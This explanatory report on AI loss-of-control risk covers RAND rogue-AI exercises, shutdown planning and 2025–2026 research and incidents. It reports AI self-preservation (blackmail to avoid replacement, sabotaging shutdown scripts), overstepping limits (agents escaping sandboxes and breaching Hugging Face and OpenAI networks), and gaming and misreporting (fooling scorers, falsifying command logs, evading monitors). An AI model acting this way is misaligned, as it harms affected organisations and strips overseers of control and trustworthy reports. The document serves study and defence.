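The levels are hard to apply, however, because the indicators overlap. If an agent copied itself to an outside server to avoid replacement and then lied about it, the incident could count as scheming, deception, self-preservation and unauthorised resource acquisition. It would then meet the Level 4 condition of three indicators in one case, even if staff deleted the copy within a minute. Several indicators also require a judgement about a system's aims. Investigators could tell from a log that an agent disabled a shutdown script, but not whether it did so to survive or because the script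 was in the way of its task.

All seven indicators also concern the AI's behaviour. Suppose the agent at the waterworks is honest, stays within its permissions and doses the chlorine correctly for ten years, while the last employee who could do it by hand retires. None of the seven indicators would have appeared. An engineer who redrew the control diagram every year and asked who could still take over would be more likely to notice that no employee could.

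## Exercises in telling a rogue AI from a human attacker, 2025 and 2026

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed their warning signs partly so that organisations could agree on a response before a crisis began. The American government seemed to have no such agreement in March 2025. That month, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025), a vice president at RAND, urged a Senate subcommittee to have plans ready for a loss of control. Mitre warned that an AGI might become an independent actor in world affairs. That spring, RAND began testing how officials might respond to such an AGI.

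### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

The exercises follow a format called "The Day After", which RAND first used to study nuclear proliferation. According to *Strategic Information Warfare*, RAND adapted the format to cyberattacks in 1995 and ran that exercise six times, refining it as it went. Smith and colleagues ran "Robot Insurgency" four times, for two hours each, and reported on it in October 2025. The players acted as the US president's senior national security advisers, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

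The scenario begins after a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The attack hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power, and similar attacks have occurred around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players have to decide who probably did it, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

In the second turn, a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through control systems worldwide, including those for water, power and robots, and have started to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

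In the first turn, before anyone knew the cause, the players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI | Quickly lock down networks around the world to stop the agents from spreading | Necessary partner |

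The first and last responses are incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation on network security. Waiting for better evidence was also risky. Players who feared more attacks were coming favoured more aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive.

They did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" options. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

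Many players thought the government's existing capabilities would not be enough. It had no quick way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model, since most experts work for private companies, and it would depend on the owners of affected networks for information. In all four runs, players wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted the government could do so selectively. They didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also wanted backups for finance, food and health care, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems.

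By the second turn, the players wanted to attack the agents but weren't sure how. Suggestions ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In two runs, players discussed what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others worried that civilians would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

### Why attribution is harder with AI agents

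Attribution usually means tracing an attack to a person, group or government. With AI agents, investigators also need to know who built the model, who started this copy of it, whether that person wanted the harm and whether anyone can still stop the agent. The last two questions separate misuse from loss of control, and correctly identifying who built the model or who started the copy may do little to answer them.

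A model's country of origin is weak evidence about who is using it. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes a campaign against South Korean financial companies in which a hacker from China allegedly used tools based on Chinese models to steal customers' data. The same hacker asked Claude Code, an American product, for help finding places to sell the data.

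People may also have reasons to lie about the cause of an attack. A government that ordered one could claim that its agents had escaped, and a company whose agents had escaped might prefer everyone to suspect foreign hackers. Players face a similar ambiguity in *Responding to the Unknown*, a simulation by the Institute for Security and Technology. They receive unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI lab, and then signs of foreign interference. The question arose in a real case in 2026, when AI agents breached the company Hugging Face.

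### Deterrence, negotiation and retaliation

The usual ways of dealing with a hostile government depend on knowing what it wants and where to find it. To deter it, one threatens something it values, such as its trade or its army, and promises to hold off if it complies. The players did not know what the AI agents valued. Omohundro's argument suggests that the agents would want to keep running, but a threat to shut them down would have given them no reason to comply, because the players were trying to shut them down anyway and nobody wanted to leave them in control of the water supply.

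Negotiation is also difficult because it requires something to offer and a counterpart that can keep a promise, and a deal with one copy of an agent might not bind the thousands of others. The players asked for a better understanding of a rogue AI's motives and psychology partly so they could communicate with it.

Choosing a target for retaliation was difficult. The agents were running on other people's machines, so attacking those machines would mostly hurt the agents' victims. Bombing the country where the agents originated might kill the engineers who knew most about stopping them.

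These difficulties come more from the lack of a known motive or owner than from the attacker being a machine. Nobody can bargain with an anonymous worm either, but an AI with known goals might respond to threats or offers. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) doesn't examine ways to deter, coerce or persuade such a system, but thinks they are probably critical to an overall strategy.

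One kind of deterrence may work without detailed knowledge of motives. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* argues that if infrastructure is robust and people are clearly willing to shut it down, an AI considering a takeover will be less sure of succeeding. This could discourage an AI that plans ahead and can wait, but it comes too late for agents that have already spread. Ordinary deterrence would still matter in that case, because the players also worried that China or another state would exploit the confusion.

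### What an exercise can and cannot show

An exercise can reveal what people would need to know and which decisions would divide them. Smith and colleagues chose this method because nobody yet understands the problem well enough to model it. The clash between the two policies towards China is a useful finding because it holds even if the story's details are unrealistic.

But the exercise gives no evidence that AI agents could carry out such an attack, because the scenario assumes they can. It also assumes that investigators identify the agents as the cause within a week, so it skips the step the players found most important. Because RAND wrote both turns in advance, the exercise couldn't test whether a recommended response would have worked.

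The findings also partly reflect the questions. The organisers asked players in the first turn who was responsible, and were looking for capabilities and plans that players wished they had, so players were likely to call for better attribution and more planning. Only 17 of the 50 players across the four runs were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The third run had one official among its 12 players, while the fourth had only officials.

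Smith and colleagues planned further runs in which players might be able to identify the attacker quickly or defend better-protected infrastructure. Comparing these with the original runs would give some evidence about which investments help, but only within RAND's scenario.

RAND and its partners ran a different scenario, in which criminals were clearly to blame, with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. At each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members, according to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model funded by the players' own government, to commit large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

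The officials knew that people were behind the attacks but still faced hard decisions. They had no agreed point at which a series of attacks became a national crisis, and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of its model's risks, and acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. So better attribution would also have solved only part of the problem in RAND's American exercise.

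### Plans for the first hours

Somani and colleagues had found the same gap in July 2025. AI companies' safety frameworks had no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and governments had no common way of analysing the risk. Warnings depended mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, though a model may behave differently once it is in use. Somani and colleagues recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition and criteria for detection, and that developers set rules for raising the alarm and practise them regularly. They also warned that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

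By September 2026 OpenAI had adopted one such rule. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Pausing when in doubt is sensible for an agent in a company's own data centre, where a mistaken pause does little harm, but much harder to justify for one that runs a hospital or a power grid.

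Any such rule depends on the alarm going off. Anthropic, another AI company, tested its own monitor ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitor never caught half of them, and it caught only eight every time.

Top executives at these companies are also rehearsing for a disaster that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Curi reports that they are preparing for the political backlash, mainly by educating members of Congress, whether the disaster is caused by rogue agents or a malicious person. Many industry insiders told Curi in October 2026 that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI said it doesn't treat its scenarios as inevitable.

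### Three classes of response

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* sets out a plan for the most severe cases. If regaining control is impossible, no emergency response will help, so people have to prevent the situation beforehand. If regaining control is possible but extremely costly, responders contain the AI, then remove it, and only then lift the containment restrictions, because lifting them too early could lead to another loss of control.

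The paper divides the measures for containing an AI into classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | What people shut down or restrict | Measures against a hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most, one data centre | Closer monitoring and isolating particular systems |
| 1 | Parts of the critical infrastructure | Shutting down groups of data centres, restricting networks and disabling robots |
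| 2 | Critical infrastructure over a wide area | Emergency shutdowns of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

Officials would move up these classes in steps against a hostile AI. For accidental losses of control, the paper prefers circuit breakers. These suit a flash crash but not gradual dependence, which the paper also calls accidental, because people who depend on a system can't safely cut it off.

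The plan also gives officials little guidance on recognising a hostile AI, which was the players' main difficulty. It leaves detection and verification to later work, but it requires extremely high confidence before a Class 2 shutdown, which according to the plan itself may be hard to reach quickly.

In a crisis, officials may also not know whether regaining control is impossible. The distinction is more useful to engineers beforehand, because they can try to move cases from "impossible" to "extremely costly". For example, robots could stop working unless people periodically renewed their authorisation, and power stations could keep a physical shutdown mechanism that no software can override. The paper builds on *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, in which Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligent system would have to obey the limits of physics and computation. Safeguards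 based on those limits wouldn't require people to outwit it.

### When the remedy is a shutdown

Vermeer considered three ways the United States could respond, alone and at short notice, to a rogue AI that had spread worldwide and threatened catastrophe, but none looked reliable.

- Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space would aim to destroy the electronics the AI needs. They might cripple power grids, and other countries could mistake them for a nuclear first strike and retaliate.
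- Shutting down the global internet would aim to stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. It would disrupt finance, public safety and industrial control, and would probably be incomplete. People would then have to remove the AI without using the internet to organise the work.
- Specialised AI tools would aim to compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down. They would do less damage, but they remain speculative, and a tool with enough freedom to win might also escape control.

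Vermeer concludes that prevention matters most, and that planning with other countries beforehand could make less destructive local and national responses possible. Vermeer deliberately left out more limited measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres. The study's pessimistic findings therefore apply to a single country acting globally in an emergency, and much less to an incident that people catch early.

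Even a limited shutdown can do more harm than the AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* suggests that the threshold for each class should roughly match the damage that the response itself would cause. This is a reasonable starting point, but damage that has already happened is a poor guide, because a shutdown can't undo it. Officials need to compare the cost of the shutdown with the further damage it would prevent. A simple version of the test is to shut down if

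*p* × *r* × *D* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that a rogue AI really is responsible, *D* is the further damage it would do, *r* is the share of that damage the shutdown would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the shutdown.

Suppose that closing a region's networks would cost $40 billion, and that a rogue AI would do another $200 billion of damage if they stayed open. If the shutdown would prevent half of that damage, it is worthwhile when officials are more than 40% sure that they are dealing with a rogue AI. If it would also hamper the people fighting the AI, and so prevent only a quarter of the damage, they need to be more than 80% sure. If it would prevent less than a fifth, it isn't worth doing even if they are certain.

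The calculation is much less helpful when *D* includes human extinction. Even a small probability could then seem to justify switching off a continent, and no one has a good way to estimate that probability during a crisis. The paper reserves Class 2 for an imminent loss of human power and requires high confidence. This reduces the chance of a disastrous false alarm but makes it more likely that officials will act too late.

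American legislators have proposed requiring kill switches in advanced AI systems. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that such a switch would cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. That seems too sweeping, since pausing one company's agent is very different from switching off everything that runs on AI. The objection gets stronger as more essential services depend on the same few models, because a mistaken or malicious use of the switch could then stop them all at once.

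Backups can improve the trade-off without making AI safer. If the region in the example had local controls and emergency supplies that reduced the cost of a shutdown to $10 billion, officials could act when they were only a little over 10% sure, and they would be less afraid to use the switch. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, food may be the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. No government has yet acted on their findings.

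## What tests and incident records have shown, 2025 and 2026

RAND assumed in its exercise that AI agents could seize water and power systems. Tests and incident records give some evidence of whether real systems could do anything similar. A useful way to sort this evidence is by the three conditions for a loss of control in the UN panel's brief of September 2026: an AI system with a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

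### Misaligned goals

The best-known experiments on goals date from 2025. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 language models from several companies access to email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

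Palisade Research, a non-profit, tested whether models would allow themselves to be shut down. The models worked through simple maths problems until a message warned them that a shutdown was coming. Even when told to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), which also covered newer models, reported sabotage rates of up to 97% under some conditions.

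Critics objected that the set-up of both experiments had produced the behaviour. The Anthropic team accepted that its scenario gave the model few options besides failing or doing harm. An employee in a real office could complain to someone else. The team also accepted that it had placed the useful secret conspicuously close to the threat. In Palisade's test, the researchers had asked the model both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without saying which mattered more. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind, in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), repeated the test with a sentence giving the shutdown priority, and the resistance disappeared.

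That result suggests that a drive to survive is a poor explanation for what Palisade first saw. It is less reassuring about whether people can control these systems, since an operator in an emergency may also give unclear instructions. It also shows why readers need the details behind news summaries. Rudaw, for example, reports that the UN panel's preliminary assessment of July 2026 found AI systems that "had resisted human attempts to shut them down".

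*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) notes that such experiments may show that a model *can* scheme when a researcher sets it up to do so, without showing that it tends to. A model that recognises a test may also hide what it would otherwise do.

Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to work around the second difficulty. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often an automated program, scores what a model produces, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically.

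To separate them, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model to hold opposite beliefs. One copy was trained on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts implying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They did this with an early and a late version of o3 from the same training run.

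| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

For most of their tests, they express the difference in log-odds, which prevents a behaviour that is already very common or very rare from hiding an effect:

Δ = logit R₁ − logit R₂, where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R))

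R₁ is how often the model does something when it believes the grader wants it and the other authority doesn't, and R₂ is how often it does the same thing when their preferences are swapped. A positive Δ means that the model tends to follow the grader's preference. The promise-breaking rates give a Δ of about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one.

The late version was already breaking its promise in nearly 87% of runs before it saw any invented documents, so the belief that the grader rewards completion didn't cause its dishonesty. It became honest when it believed that the grader rewards honesty, though a different belief might undo that.

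The team found a similar trend in choices of no moral importance, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence on the model grew during training, while the model's choices between users, company leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. The growth was weaker and less certain on two of the four main tests. A model that other researchers had trained to cheat was also far more sensitive to the grader than the same model without that training. On one choice of coding style, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the model without the training.

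These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so they aren't the model that the public used. The beliefs were also artificial. The researchers planted them through training because some models, when told what a grader wanted, treated the statement as a trap.

Reward-seeking is a different fault from the power-seeking that Omohundro and Bostrom described. A model that seeks a grader's approval may behave very well while someone competent is grading it. But it would also do well on tests for misaligned goals, and nobody knows what it would do once it inferred that no one was checking.

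Agents doing ordinary work also seem to pursue short-term aims. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or went beyond what they were allowed to do in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. This fits Bales's point that a system with a narrow goal gains little from running civilisation, though an agent can still break into somebody's computers to get a test score.

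### The capability to break in

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. It reported that both OpenAI models had compromised AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. AISI had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in. Both models did original security research, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. AISI had first seen a model beat its small, weakly defended test network only that April.

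The task was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

This result bears on both misuse and loss of control, because finding and exploiting a weakness takes the same skills whoever chooses the target. In AISI's test, people chose the target and the models followed instructions, so it directly showed only the kind of tool that the extortionist in the earlier blackout would want. A misaligned agent could use the same skills for its own purposes.

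The missing safeguards mainly limit what the result implies about misuse, because making a model refuse harmful requests does little to stop it from acting on its own initiative. The extra starting access is a serious reason to doubt that the result applies to an attack from outside, but it matters less for an agent that a utility has installed, which already has some access. The absence of defenders makes both misuse and loss of control look more dangerous than they would be at a well-run company.

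Criminals have so far got results with much less than artificial general intelligence. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes an account by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre of attacks in which people used AI agents. The attacks exploited known weaknesses, and the agents used tools that a typical attacker already had, but the speed, persistence and cost of the attacks had changed.

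An agent that nobody controls would also have to keep itself running and stay hidden from people looking for it. METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, but were significantly worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. METR tested models from early 2026, before Astra existed, and AISI's network had no defenders to hide from. It is therefore much less clear how well the newest models can evade a determined search than how well they can break into a network.

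### Environments that allow it

METR's conclusion comes from its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

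METR's report concluded that AI agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running while the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* quotes the report's phrase "means, motive, and opportunity", which closely matches the UN panel's three conditions, and adds that six months earlier agents did not have all three.

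For the report, METR collected incidents in which agents took steps that were clearly against their users' intentions. The catalogue, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 of them:

- 18 come from METR's own tests of what the models could do.
- 24 come from public documents, and METR believes that most of these happened during real use.
- 2 come from companies that reported them anonymously.

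METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the common criticism that scenarios are contrived applies much less here than to the 2025 experiments. It graded each incident on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how hard it tried to hide this. The grades depend on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. At the lowest level, the agent stays within its task. At the highest, it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down.

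In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled its user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident if somebody had applied it.

The catalogue is a poor guide to which company has the worst agents. Anthropic's own publications supplied 21 of the incidents, largely because Anthropic publishes incidents in detail. A language model assigned the finer grades, sometimes from very brief descriptions. METR can't rule out far more severe incidents that a company never noticed or reported.

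A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have raised the alarm almost immediately. The most capable models still needed to reason in words to do hard tasks, so reading that reasoning was likely to work. This protection would weaken if future models could plan without writing anything down. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argued in December that people's ability to detect a loss of control had already fallen behind what AI can do.

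Some agents reached real systems during tests. Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents had exceeded their authorised scope during cybersecurity evaluations. In OpenAI's case, agents breached Hugging Face. AISI's case was more severe than it had anticipated. According to Scientific American, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a real open-source software project, invented online identities, and tried to pressure one maintainer into approving malicious code.

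Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that none of the three incidents seems to have happened in ordinary commercial use, and that the evaluations had reduced safeguards or permissive conditions. It also warns against treating the incidents as one kind of failure, because their causes and remedies differ. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places them at Level 2 of the institute's scale of warning signs. Because the safeguards were weak, these cases are better evidence about AI laboratories, where people deliberately give their strongest models the fewest restrictions, than about the products that customers use.

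### Counting incidents

In late August 2026, The Guardian reported a sharp rise in cases of AI systems escaping their users' control. The figures came from the Loss of Control Observatory, a British project that AISI funds. It recorded 306 incidents in July, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 for the year so far, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn of* (2026) also reports that the monthly number almost doubled.

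*Scheming in the wild*, the study behind the observatory, explains how incidents were counted. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI together with suspicious behaviour or a shocked reaction. Posts also had to include an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model removed most irrelevant posts. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the rest from 0 to 9 by how strongly they suggested that an AI system had pursued something its user didn't want or had hidden what it was doing. The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5 and merged reports of the same event.

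| Stage | Number, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring at least 5 | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest qualifying score, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that case, an agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software package. When a volunteer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing the volunteer of prejudice. In a more typical case, an agent whose owner had revoked its access to a chat service took over another agent's account and kept posting.

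The scoring seems fairly dependable. On a sample of 52 posts, Opus agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other. But the reviewers saw the same screenshots, so their agreement can't show that the screenshots were genuine or that the users understood what happened.

The number of incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7, and the number expressing a negative reaction to AI rose by a factor of 1.3. More discussion of AI is therefore unlikely to explain the increase in incidents on its own.

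Growth in the use of agents could also explain the rise in reported incidents. Companies released several more capable agents during those five months, and many people adopted them. If agents did five times as many tasks and misbehaved in the same small share of them, the count would rise fivefold even if no system had become less trustworthy. Nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks there were. Users may also have learned to post better evidence, such as a log instead of a complaint, so more posts would meet the threshold for being counted. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge all this, but they think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, because many users never post and many firms forbid it.

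The published figures are much stronger evidence of a steep rise during the winter than of continued growth through the summer. The News International's headline calls July's 306 incidents a record, but that is about ten a day, roughly the rate the original study had already found in the weeks before 12 March. If the annual total runs to the end of July, the months from January to May averaged 240, so June was unusually quiet, which partly explains the "almost double" figure. The observatory may also have changed its method since the original study, which would make the two counts hard to compare.

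OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database that relies heavily on news reports, covers the news about the observatory's total. Adding the two sources together would therefore count the same events twice.

### How much anyone lost

Most of the harm in the observatory's records was minor or easy to repair, with some exceptions. One coding agent deleted a system that held two and a half years of students' work. Another misunderstood a request to clear a cache and wiped a user's drive, including years of photographs. At Amazon Web Services, which rents computers to many other businesses, an agent decided to delete and rebuild an environment, causing a 13-hour outage.

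Some of the lost files may be unrecoverable, but there is no sign that any of these agents kept running against its owner's will. The agent at Amazon also did not keep control of the infrastructure it disrupted. Shaffer Shane and colleagues add that incompetence could explain the worst of these cases just as well as a hidden aim could.

None of these tests or records shows an AI system running a power grid, waterworks or port in defiance of the people responsible for it, and none shows a loss of control that people could not reverse.

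The absence of such a case is only moderately reassuring, because few of these researchers were looking where one would occur. METR studied AI companies, and the observatory reads posts on X, where a water company's control logs are unlikely to appear. The evidence for the three conditions also comes largely from different systems: a version of o3 without safety training, Astra without its safeguards, and the agents that AI companies were using in early 2026. It therefore doesn't establish that any single system met all three. The UN panel, however, thought that the conditions were all present in one real event, the breach of Hugging Face.

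## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026 and the dispute over what to call it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They also broke into part of OpenAI's own research network. Nobody told them to do either. OpenAI, the UN panel and their critics mostly agree on what happened but disagree about whether to call it a step towards losing control of AI, corporate negligence, or software doing what its makers had trained it to do.

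### What happened from May to July

OpenAI trains and tests many of its agents in sandboxes, isolated computers that limit what an agent can reach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, during training runs for research models the company never meant to release. On 12 May an agent left a note in a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file, though most of these agents were supposed to work alone. By 26 May one had reached the internet against OpenAI's wishes, and by 26 June agents had gained administrator access to the shared service.

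On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the agents' messages, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests. One of these was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof of success. On 8 July agents working on these tasks set up a new message board.

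METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% were copies of one unreleased research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was running without some of its usual safeguards.

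The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. They ran commands on dozens of them and obtained a limited amount of private data before Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Other agents turned back to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to a research cluster. An alert that day led OpenAI to begin shutting down the tests.

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until 20 July. Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its agents had used, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack. The players in RAND's exercise had also struggled to work out who was behind an attack by AI agents, but in this case even the agents' own developer took days to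 do so.

No person directed the steps, but the agents often gave one another instructions. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. OpenAI says another agent stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that its user had asked it to attack the test software, not an outside company. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had stopped carried on as if it had received permission. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop others from transferring private data.

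### Why the agents did it

Early accounts said the agents were looking for answers. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for material that would help them pass ExploitGym. An employee who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

METR found that the agents had little need to steal the flag, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to calculate it for any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check both the flag and how they got it. Many had a task that nobody could solve in the intended way, so they looked for a general way to fool the scorer. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. Platformer reported that METR's findings had overturned the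 earlier story about an answer key.

OpenAI still calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, but it accepts that most of the agents already had the right flag, and that in many cases they kept attacking Hugging Face because they thought the flag wasn't enough. The two accounts therefore differ mainly in emphasis. METR's better fits the attack on Hugging Face, while OpenAI's better fits the start of the search, since an agent looking for solutions on 9 July broke into an application that became a base for later attacks. The agents were wrong to think they needed more than the flag. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

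The difference matters because an agent that learns to deceive its scorer can cheat on any task with that scorer, not just the one task whose answer it could look up. Some of these methods could also deceive people. METR found that agents had falsified the record of some of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small and fairly obvious trials. In the cases METR examined, the agents wrote about deceiving the automated scorer, not human investigators, but investigators might read the same record.

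This behaviour resembles the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues had measured in o3, since the agents acted on a false belief about what a scorer would reward. But reward-seeking is only a partial explanation. Some agents risked ruining their own task by running experiments to get information for the others, which is an odd way to seek a higher score. OpenAI believes this cooperation grew out of training in which it taught agents to work in teams.

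Impossible tasks seem to have played a large part in the incident. Before it, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These tasks were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. METR says ExploitGym's creators think 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

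The figures don't prove that impossible tasks alone caused the trouble. A stuck agent also works longer, which gives it more chances to find a message board, and OpenAI found that the agents behind the incident had used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning. Both explanations support training agents to report that a task is broken and stop, which OpenAI says it is now doing.

### How far to trust the inquiry

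METR's inquiry was short for an event of this size. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most extremely long, and used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read many of them. METR warns that Sol made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled the investigators without their noticing. The investigators couldn't question the main research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

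OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, agreed a list of seven questions with the investigators, and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR therefore didn't examine the first weeks of unauthorised messages, the later break-in at OpenAI, the quality of the company's safeguards, or whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. METR accepted no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about what to write, but it stands by its conclusions.

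Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that a company with a lot to lose decided who would investigate it and what the investigators would see. They don't blame the three researchers. One of those researchers, Ajeya Cotra of METR, made a similar point and said that the public shouldn't have to depend on companies choosing to invite outsiders.

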